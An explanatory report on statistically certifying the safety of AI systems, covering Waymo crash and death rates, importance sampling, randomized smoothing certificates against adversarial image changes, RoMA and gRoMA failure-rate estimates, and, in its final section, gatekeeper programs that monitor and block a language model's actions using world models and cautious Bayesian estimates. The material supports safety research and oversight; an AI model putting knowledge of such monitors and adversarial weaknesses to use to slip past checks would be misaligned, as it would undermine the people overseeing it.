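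Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS's is 1.27, partly because the IIHS averages over the whole urban area and doesn't adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate there, 0.67, is about half of even the lower benchmark. We can therefore be confident that its cars are in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but much less confident in Waymo's figure of 90% fewer for that city.

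Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which made up 31 of the 64 in the IIHS sample. This can't explain most of it, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag figures are just as good. New cars are also safer than old ones, but a 25-million-mile insurance study that Waymo cites found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in recent models. IIHS's president describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). No other company publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison.

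### What we can say about deaths

The American traffic death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). That figure counts people killed on all roads. Teoh and colleagues collected data that allow a closer comparison with Waymo. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in its first 50 million miles, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none over that distance.

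We would expect human drivers to have about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of its fatal crashes, because it thinks it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Three of its crashes are known to have caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports are still missing for others. At least one was fatal, because in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other vehicles.

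| Waymo's fatal crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate | Highest true rate consistent with the count, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.8 times the human rate |
| 2 | 6% | 1.05 times |
| 3 | 15% | 1.3 times |

Even three would be only half the expected number, so Waymo's cars are probably less deadly than human drivers. We could say so with 95% confidence only if the count were one. The count includes crashes that Waymo did nothing to cause, as it should, because the human figure includes them too. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another such crash in Dallas in August 2026, after the period in the table.

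### Sampling dangerous scenarios on purpose

A tester with a simulator can estimate a rare failure much faster by running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic, q(x) the probability that the tester runs it, and f(x) = 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. After n runs, the estimated crash rate is

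(1/n) × Σ f(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i).

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the driverless car hits it in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash per million encounters. The tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of her runs, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 runs she sees about 50 crashes, and her estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. With ordinary traffic she would need 50 million runs to see as many crashes.

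But the weights are only as accurate as her assumptions about traffic. If real drivers brake hard five times as often as she assumed, the true rate is five in a million. If the real brakes are also worse than the simulated ones, so that the car crashes in 3% of cases instead of 1%, the true rate is 15 in a million. More runs would only narrow her confidence interval around the wrong number. The estimate also leaves out any scenario she never runs, however deadly.

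DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a version that guards against some of these errors. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, fits a statistical model to early results to predict which conditions lead to failures, and runs extra tests under those conditions. It draws the remaining tests from ordinary conditions, which can reveal failures the model missed. If half the tests are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, so a single unexpected crash can't dominate the estimate. In trials on a cruise control system and a drone, this method gave tighter bounds than ordinary sampling. DNV acknowledges that the bounds still depend on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions.

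### Proving a threshold and then lowering it

He and colleagues want developers to prove that a car's failure rate is below a threshold θ, improve the car, and then prove a lower threshold. They call this "provable probabilistic safety". A developer would first prove that the car never fails in some set of simpler scenarios. For the rest, it would have to show that

simulated failure rate + sampling error + simulator error + traffic error < θ.

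In the braking example, the simulated rate is one in a million. The simulator error is (3% − 1%) × 0.0001, or two in a million, and the traffic error is 3% × (0.0005 − 0.0001), or 12 in a million. These add up to the true rate of 15 in a million because the sampling error, the only one of the three errors that shrinks with more runs, is close to zero.

The developer must limit the other two errors without knowing the true rate, which He and colleagues admit is hard. The traffic error can't exceed the model's largest error in the probability of any set of scenarios. Certifying one crash in a million from this limit alone would require the model to be accurate to within one in a million for every set, and checking that could take as much real driving as counting the crashes. The task is much easier if the danger has a known and fairly common cause, because an event that happens once in 10,000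 encounters, such as hard braking, is easy to count on real roads. Importance sampling is therefore most useful for dangers that somebody has already thought of, a limitation it shares with the event trees used for reactors.

He and colleagues give an example of an acceptable threshold, a crash rate of 5 × 10^-7 "per population", which half the respondents in a survey would accept. Liu, Yang and Xu conducted that survey and reported it in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019). According to *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), they questioned a convenience sample of 499 people in Tianjin, China, half of them about self-driving cars. Half of those asked about self-driving cars accepted a rate that was 1/350 of the world's traffic death rate of 17.4 per 100,000 people. That is about 5 × 10^-7, so the threshold is a yearly death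 rate per person, not a crash rate.

In the United States, with about 340 million people, this threshold would allow 170 road deaths a year, or one per 19 billion miles, since Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year. By the zero-failure formula, a developer would have to drive 56 billion miles without a death to demonstrate that its cars meet the threshold. That is about 200 times as far as Waymo has driven. Yet a small fleet could meet the threshold while being extremely dangerous. A single car that killed one person every year would pass, because one death is far below the limit of 170. Setting the limit per mile would avoid this problem.

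The respondents also rated each risk separately, without having to choose between driverless cars and the human drivers they would replace. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers kill 1,200 people in 100 billion miles. Cars half as deadly would kill 600 fewer, but a regulator who insisted on the survey's threshold would reject those cars. Liu and colleagues also derived a looser "tolerable" level, at which driverless cars are four to five times as safe as human drivers, and Waymo's record on injuries is about that good.

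### Expanding in stages

Nobody can measure the death rate in advance, but an operator can limit the harm by starting small. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. If its cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, the chance of a fatal crash in 2020 would have been 1.6%, but we would expect between four and five fatal crashes in 2024. Before expanding that far, the operator needs evidence that rules out such a high rate.

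Injury crashes can provide evidence of a fleet's safety sooner than fatal crashes can. Human drivers in the IIHS data had about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, so two million miles without one supports 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse. The same confidence about fatal crashes requires 136 million miles without one. Using injuries in place of deaths assumes that driverless cars have the same ratio of fatal to injury crashes as human drivers, who have about one fatal crash for every 68 with non-fatal injuries. A driverless car that rarely has minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a lorry would have a different ratio.

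The operator should also decide beforehand what would make it pause the service. Suppose it will pause after five injury crashes in a million miles. A fleet three times as dangerous as human drivers has a 46% chance of reaching that number in any given million miles, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers has a 2% chance. For a fleet with the injury rate the IIHS found for Waymo, the chance is about one in 90,000. The operator could widen the service each time the fleet completes a stage without a pause, much as airliners get credit for flights without surprises.

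Some failures need correcting before anyone is hurt, and a crash count won't reveal them. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo's cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The cars had also passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and Waymo recalled its software to correct this. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it. The correction may have helped if the fleet also drove many more miles afterwards, but it did not end the problem. Waymo reported no collisions with anyone in these incidents.

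Because of distribution shift, a company should go back to a small fleet in each new kind of city, even if its cars have an excellent record elsewhere. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its five areas get little snow. In Austin, the IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate, though this was based on only two crashes.

### How much evidence survives a software update

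Waymo adds up its miles across all versions of its software because each version alone has driven too few. The total shows whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but a passenger wants to know about the version driving today. He et al. would require a new proof after every update, since one update can change a car's behaviour a great deal, but they know of no effective solution in practical use. Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, which it prepares before releasing each version.

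Miles driven by the old version are still evidence about the new one if most updates change little. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that an update is no worse than the old version, which had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and is certain that it is at most ten times as bad. The expected rate is then at most 0.95 × 0.67 + 0.05 × 6.7, or 0.97 per million miles. That is 45% above the old rate but well below the human rate. The calculation depends on both judgements about the update, so the developer needs evidence for them, such as results from rerunning every past near miss in simulation.

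Comparing the new version with the old one on the road is slow. To detect whether an update doubles the rate of injury crashes, a developer could drive 20 million miles with it and withdraw it if there were 20 or more such crashes. The developer would withdraw a harmless update about 5% of the time and keep one that doubled the rate about 7% of the time. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would need five weeks, during which the bad update would cause about 13 extra injury crashes. Installing the update on a tenth of the fleet would expose fewer people each week but take almost a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the software by then.

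### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors owned, won permission in August 2023 to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and it did.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

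The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the missing information. Cruise soon stopped running driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

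The DMV had good reason to act without knowing the fleet's crash rate, which can't be inferred with much confidence from a single crash, because every Cruise car ran the same software and might have moved off with a person underneath it. The DMV also depended on Cruise for the evidence that would have justified letting the cars continue. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but they could not calculate a rate without comparable mileage data. They want companies to report their monthly miles for every location. Regulators who approve expansion in stages should also have direct access to crash recordings rather than rely on what a company chooses to show them.

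### How safe regulators require the cars to be

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government planned to have the full approval scheme running in 2027. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* describes an earlier Law Commission proposal with two paths to authorisation. One path was through type approval, in which officials approve a vehicle design before it goes on sale.

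The UN's vehicle rules, which many countries apply, also refer to a careful and competent driver but describe one in more detail. Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane, forbids the system to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Its guidance models a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to brake. The automated car must avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. In January 2026, UN experts agreed a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which also refers to a careful and competent driver.

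The United States sets no overall level of safety that a driverless car must reach before it carries passengers. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. States may require their own permits, as California does.

A careful driver is a stricter benchmark than an average one. Suppose drunk, distracted and speeding drivers account for a tenth of all miles but half of all fatal crashes. Everyone else's fatal crash rate is then 0.5/0.9, or 56% of the average. The distance a developer has to drive without a fatal crash therefore rises from 136 million miles to about 245 million. Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers drive, so their crash rate is unknown.

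Developers compare their cars with careful drivers one scenario at a time. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in place of each human driver. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the car would avoid many crashes that people cause, but it can't show how often the car would cause crashes of its own, because the sample contains only human drivers' crashes.

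## Certifying neural networks by random sampling

Driverless cars use neural networks to recognise pedestrians and road signs, and a change too slight for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image. Developers want a certificate that no change below a certain size alters the network's classification. Exact proofs are infeasible for most large networks, so researchers have developed certificates based on random sampling.

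### Why exact proofs are limited to small networks

Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. To prove that no small change to the network's input alters its answer, a program may have to consider every combination of units that the change could switch on or off. Each extra unit can double the number of combinations, so 300 units can have up to 2^300. Good programs rule out most combinations in groups, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. Bensalem and colleagues point out that such methods have to restrict the number of neurons or the number of input values that may change.

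Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, ran a program that calculates exactly what share of the inputs in a region a network gets wrong. They gave it 24 hours for each of five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only about 300 neurons each, and it finished none of them. Deciding whether any input fails is easier than measuring the share that do, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs.

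Developers can get proofs for much larger networks if they design the networks to make proofs easier. If a change of size 1 in the image can move the network's score by at most K, and the score is m away from the point where the answer flips, then no change smaller than m/K alters the answer. In an ordinary network, a useful K is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid K, but if each of 50 layers can double a difference, the result is 2^50, which is too large to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so K stays at 1 however many layers there are. They built image classifiers with one to two billion parameters this way, all with deterministic certificates. The method can't certify an existing network trained in the usual way.

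### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues certify any image classifier, whatever its size, by changing how the operator uses it. The operator shows the network many copies of the image with random noise added, and takes the answer it gives most often. The procedure for one image is:

1. Make 100 copies, add fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and note the network's most common answer, A.
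2. Make another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many the network labels A.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that the network answers A to a noisy copy, with confidence 1 − a.
4. If p is above ½, certify A for every change smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, issue no certificate.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the tester also has an upper bound q on the probability of the second most common answer, the radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to the formula in step 4 when q = 1 − p.

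Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network answers A to 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. With a = 0.001, p is 0.989 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.29, so the certified radius is about 1.15.

The formula works because a change of size d to an image shifts its cloud of noisy copies by d, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap if d is small compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that the share of copies labelled A after the change can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), whatever the network's internal structure. In the example, a change of size 0.5 can reduce that share from 98.9% to 90% at worst, so A remains the majority answer. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p and q alone.

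As in the Miller-Rabin test, all the probability comes from the verifier's own random choices, and a theorem covers every change an attacker might pick. The certificate is of the "never" type: no change smaller than R alters the majority answer, and the chance that this is wrong is at most a. Like the primality tests, it is vulnerable to an attacker who can predict the random numbers and prepare for them.

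The certificate covers only the majority answer, so an operator who goes back to showing the network each image once has no certificate. A certified answer can also be wrong, since a network that consistently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still get a certificate. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted the images for which the answer was both correct and certified in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

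| Size of change | Correct and certified | Correct with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These are small changes. A change of size 1 can turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by about 3% each. A sticker that turned 100 pixels from black to white would be a change of size 10. More noise extends the radius but makes the network less accurate overall.

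### Issuing many certificates

With a = 0.001, a developer who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten wrong certificates, and she can't tell which ones are wrong. To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 are right, she can divide the permitted 0.001 chance of error equally among them, using a = 10^-7 for each.

The stricter standard requires relatively little extra sampling. In the best case, where the network gives the same answer to every noisy copy, the number of copies needed for a given radius is proportional to ln(1/a), so it rises from 100,000 to about 233,000. In the example with 99,000 matching answers, keeping the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many copies. She could also stay with 100,000 copies and accept a radius of 1.13 instead of 1.15.

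Repeated attempts on the same image are a bigger problem than a large number of images. An image with a 0.1% chance of wrongly getting a certificate on each attempt has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 1,000 attempts, just as a bad lot of shells is more likely to pass inspection if it is resubmitted. The operator should keep the first verdict on each image and limit how many near-copies one user can submit.

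Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, and much of the later work has aimed to reduce the computation required. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities. This cuts the computation per image nearly tenfold and removes the need to train the network on noisy images.

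In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) go further and give up part of the guarantee. They use a sample of images to calibrate a quick rule, such as approving an answer if the network's score is above a threshold. Checking an image then takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, plus 50 to find the majority answer. On ImageNet, the rule approved 56% of images for changes up to size 0.14, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing.

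But the quick rule's certificate guarantees only that, with the setting they used, on average at most 5% of future images will be ones where an attacker has changed the answer and the rule still approves it. These errors can be concentrated in one kind of image. If stop signs make up 4% of the images, the rule could approve a wrong answer for every altered stop sign and still stay within that limit. Ordinary smoothing gives each stop sign its own certificate. An operator can get some of the benefit of both by using smoothing on the images that the quick rule rejects, but this reduces the total number of runs only by a factor of 2.4.

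### Levy and Perl's proposal

Randomized smoothing certifies one answer at a time, but a regulator has to approve or refuse a whole system. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) criticize the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks for requiring acceptable risk without giving a number or a way to measure it. They propose two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate, δ, and an input domain, ε, which is the range of noise, glare or rewording that the system must cope with. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

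RoMA (Levy and Katz, 2021) was the first tool to measure how often random alterations make a network misread one image. It makes about 1,000 altered copies of the image and records the network's highest score for any wrong label on each copy. A copy counts as a failure if that score is above a chosen threshold. Failures may be too rare to appear among 1,000 copies, so RoMA fits a normal distribution to the scores and estimates the failure rate as the share of the curve above the threshold. In one example, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a failure rate of about 4%.

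Before using the curve, RoMA uses a statistical test to check whether the scores look normally distributed. If they don't, it rescales them with a power function and tests again. If they fail again, it gives no result. In experiments on 10,000 small photographs, the scores passed the first test for fewer than 13% of images. Even with rescaling, RoMA gave no result for 10% to 18% of the images, depending on the experiment.

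The second tool averages RoMA's results over many images in a category, such as "pedestrian", and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far the average could be from the true value. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) tested it on 100 photographs in each of ten categories. The average share of altered copies that passed ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The team expected a high score for aeroplanes because all the photographs in that category showed one model of Airbus that also appeared in the training data.

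Levy and Perl's certificate covers random alterations, such as scratches on a lens, but not attackers who search for rare failures. Randomized smoothing covers the worst change of a given size but does not give a failure rate for the system.

### A risk budget for automatic braking

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours as the acceptable rate and divide it among the conditions that could make the camera fail:

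w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ ≤ 10^-9,

where each w is the share of time for which a condition applies and each P is the failure rate while it does. Their conditions are glare, a scratched lens and electrical noise in the sensor, which is always present. They give no measurements, so the numbers in the table are invented to show how the budget works.

| Condition | Share of driving time | Failure limit per hour while it lasts | Contribution to the total |
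|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.4 in a billion | 0.4 in a billion |
| Glare | 1% | 30 in a billion | 0.3 in a billion |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 300 in a billion | 0.3 in a billion |

The failure budget gives engineers a useful list of targets, and it allows more failures under rare conditions than under common ones. But it has no entry for conditions nobody listed, such as fog, or for combinations such as glare on a scratched lens, where the scratches scatter the light. Testing glare and scratches separately can't bound the failure rate when they occur together.

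### Can these tools certify one failure in a billion?

Levy and Perl note that the developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. The zero-failure formula requires about 4.6 billion trials without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 10^-9. At 1,000 images a second, those trials would take 53 days, which is feasible for a developer.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl cite, requires far more samples. Under the inequality, the chance that an average of n results between 0 and 1 falls short of the true value by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). For t = 10^-9 and 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10^18, which would take 73 million years at the same speed. The inequality requires so many samples because it allows for results as variable as coin tosses, whereas a system that almost never fails gives nearly the same result every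 time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

RoMA avoids the billions of trials by assuming that scores follow a normal curve, but its samples provide almost no evidence about the part of the curve above the failure threshold. A failure rate of 10^-9 corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 scores is usually only a little over three. Suppose a network fails abruptly on one altered image in 100,000 and otherwise gives scores that fit a normal curve with 10^-9 of its area above the threshold. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 altered copies include no abrupt failure. The scores would then probably pass the normality test, and RoMA would report a failure rate of about 10^-9 when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl mention this danger.

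Even if the scores are exactly normal, small estimation errors matter a great deal this far into the tail. If the true standard deviation were 5% higher than the estimate, which can easily happen with 1,000 samples, the true failure rate would be five to six times the calculated one.

Levy and Perl cite the 2025 comparison with exact counts as evidence of RoMA's accuracy, since RoMA was never wrong by more than one percentage point. The exact program finished on six small artificial networks, which failed on between 10.6% and 95% of inputs. One percentage point is ten million times a failure rate of 10^-9, so the comparison shows that RoMA can measure common failures but not whether it can measure very rare ones.

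The published results from gRoMA are also far too imprecise. The team accepted an error of five percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality also requires a range in which each image's score must lie, and the team estimated a narrow one from the spread of the scores, although a score can be anything from 0 to 1. With the full range and 100 images, the inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the average is more than five points too high.

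A more basic problem is the choice of images. gRoMA skips any image that the network misreads before alteration, and Levy and Perl would do the same for the braking system. If the network missed a pedestrian in the original photograph, the test would not count that as a failure. Testing more altered copies of each photograph also can't substitute for testing more photographs. If the network is easily confused in 1% of street scenes, a sample of 100 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none of those scenes, even if the developer makes 46 million copies of each photograph.

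Text is even harder to certify. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested a small language model that judges whether a film review is positive. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores appeared normally distributed for 82% of sentences. When they changed single characters to imitate typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after rescaling. RoMA estimated that the model judged 94.4% of these altered sentences correctly, close to the exact figure of 94.6%, but the estimate no longer had a statistical guarantee. In such cases, Levy and Perl suggest either checking every possible alteration, which is feasible only for small domains, or narrowing the domain until the scores look normal. With the second option, the tool's limits determine what the certificate covers, so it may exclude typing errors that users will make.

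Finally, to convert a failure rate per altered image into a failure rate per hour, the developer would need to know how failures cluster and how often a pedestrian is in the way when they do. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If the network misread each picture independently with probability 10^-9, it would misread one about every 9,000 hours. One misread picture may be harmless, because the next arrives a thirtieth of a second later. But a scratch stays on the lens, so a failure can last for many pictures in a row.

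### Separating the value judgement from the measurement

The first half of the proposal, setting an acceptable failure rate, doesn't depend on RoMA, so the rate would still stand if a better statistical tool appeared. Levy and Perl compare the rate to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will die at legal speeds. Engineering can't determine what the rate should be. The authority should publish it before testing, for the same reason that munitions buyers and sellers agree on a sampling plan in advance. Anyone with access to the system can then repeat the test against the same rate.

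The authority would have to give its failure limit a unit and a confidence level, and somebody other than the developer should choose the test scenes. The authority should also set the limit for the system being certified instead of borrowing aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. American traffic kills about one person every three million hours of driving, if cars average 30 miles an hour, so aviation's limit is about 300 times lower than the current death rate. An emergency brake also supports a driver who is watching the road. A brake that stopped for 99 out of 100 pedestrians whom drivers had missed would save many lives, but the aviation limit would keep it off the market. Braking hard for no reason is a separate danger and needs its own limit.

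### When a certificate expires

Distribution shift affects these certificates differently. Randomized smoothing produces a new certificate for each input image. In snow, it may certify fewer images, but the certificates it does produce are as trustworthy as before. A failure rate from gRoMA, or the quick rule of Zargarbashi and colleagues, is valid only while the inputs resemble the ones used in testing. In the braking budget, if the car moves to a city where glare is present 5% of the time instead of 1%, the total rises from 1 to 2.2 failures in a billion hours.

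Levy and Perl accept that such a shift invalidates the certified rate. They propose that the car monitor its surroundings and stop safely when conditions leave the approved domain. That works for heavy snow, which a car can detect, but a gradual change in how often glare occurs would not trigger a stop.

A certificate based on past data can fail badly when conditions change, as a study of power grids shows. Grid operators must ensure that losing any one line won't overload another. Calculating the effect of every possible outage takes too long, so they make a quick estimate and skip the full calculation for outages that it rates as safe. The simplest certificate in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) uses past data to set a threshold for the estimate, so that at most 15% of the skipped outages should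 cause an overload. When the load on three model grids moved away from past levels, the share reached 50% to 86% on two of them.

Adjusting the threshold as results came in helped, but not enough. On the largest grid under stress, the quick estimate predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that did cause one. No threshold on that estimate could separate those outages from the safe ones.

Manoharan's remedy is a new random audit in every period, in which the operator runs the full calculation on a sample of outages and uses the results to decide which others to skip. With a 15% budget and 90% confidence, the sample must include at least 15 skippable outages with no overload among them. If the audit shows that the quick estimate is poor, the operator checks more outages. Overloads among the unchecked outages stayed below 2% on all three grids, and the operator avoided 29% to 75% of the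 full calculations. Under a new controller that minimised cost and ignored the effect of losing a line, the share avoided fell to 16%, but the violation rate stayed within the budget.

The audit works because the full calculation gives a reliable answer for each sampled outage. An operator of an AI system could do the same wherever people can judge a random sample of its outputs. But the sample size rises quickly as the budget shrinks. With a budget of 1% instead of 15%, the method had to check every outage on two of the three grids.

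In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) keep old certificates but recheck at every step whether each one still applies. Their robot steers around obstacles with a safety margin for errors in predicting its own movement. It starts with a large margin known to be safe and tests smaller ones as it drives, using the same kind of bet as the munitions inspector who can stop at any time. In one example, 62 steps in a row with errors within a margin are enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that errors exceed that margin less than 10% of the time.

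Such a certificate shows only that the risk was low enough at some point during the test. Before each later step, the robot calculates how much the risk could have risen since then, based on how far its position, speed and commands differ from those in the test and how much outside disturbances may have changed. In one set of simulations, each certificate covered a risk below 25% and the overall limit was 30%, so the robot used the smaller margin only while the possible rise was at most five percentage points, and otherwise went back to the large one. It also started new tests at regular intervals, each with a smaller share of the total error allowance.

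The risk in these maze simulations is the chance of a prediction error larger than the margin. Such errors are much more common than collisions. The risk never went over the limit, and the best version finished in 51 seconds on average, compared with 54 for a robot that always used the large margin. Two earlier methods that control only the long-run average went over the limit at some point in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs.

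The method depends on knowing in advance how fast the risk can rise. Engineers can work this out for a robot from its mechanics and the layout of the obstacles. Nobody can do the same for a language model whose users start asking about new subjects, so its certificate would need fresh audits or a short expiry date instead.

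## AI gatekeepers that approve or block each action

A gatekeeper is a program that checks each action a language model is about to take. It estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. This gives operators an alternative to certifying the model in advance for every request it might get, which nobody can do. Judging one action in a known situation is easier than judging every action in every situation, but the gatekeeper still has to predict what each action will do in the world, possibly millions of times.

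### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a safety approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether an output's effects, as predicted by the world model, meet the specification, and produces either a proof that they do or a bound on the probability that they don't.

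On a power grid, for example, the world model would cover the lines, the loads and the weather. The specification might allow a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout in the next hour. The verifier would check each switching operation the AI proposed. The check doesn't depend on how the AI works inside, so the operator could use it with any AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, and think that strong assurance needs level 8 or higher.

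| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Test results, from improvised tests to standard and randomly varied ones |
| 4–5 | Results of an automated search for inputs that make the system fail |
| 6–7 | An estimate from a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
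| 9 | A bound that the true probability of failure can't exceed, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | A level 9 proof that is short enough for people to read and check |

Even a level 9 bound holds only relative to the world model. If the model of the grid leaves out ice on the lines, a bound of one in a million doesn't apply to icy days. If the modellers don't know how likely the possibilities are, they can list them without probabilities, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour. A grid model might give a probability for each equipment fault but only list the repair crew's possible responses.

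### The most alarming plausible theory

Several world models usually fit the evidence, and they may differ on whether an action is dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose that the gatekeeper keep many world models and judge each action by the one that predicts the most danger among those still plausible. Each model starts with a weight, called its prior probability, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data.

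To decide which theories are plausible, the gatekeeper ranks them by weight. It keeps a theory if that theory's weight, divided by the combined weight of the theory and all those ranked above it, is at least the cut-off.

| Theory | Weight | Fraction to compare with the cut-off | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 0.01% |
| B | 25% | 26% | 0.1% |
| C | 4% | 4% | 2% |
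| D | 1% | 1% | 60% |

With a cut-off of 3%, the gatekeeper drops theory D and puts the risk at 2%. With a cut-off of 0.4%, it keeps D and puts the risk at 60%. The weighted average risk across the four theories is 0.7%, so an operator with a limit of 1% would allow the action if they used the average, but block it if they used the cautious rule with either cut-off.

Bengio and colleagues proved that if the cut-off is below a times the true theory's starting weight, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk, with confidence 1 − a. If the true theory started with a weight of 10%, a cut-off of 0.4% gives 95% confidence, while a cut-off of 3% gives slightly less than 70%. The proof resembles the argument about the munitions inspector's bets, with at most a one in 20 chance that the data ever reduce the true theory's weight to a twentieth of its starting value.

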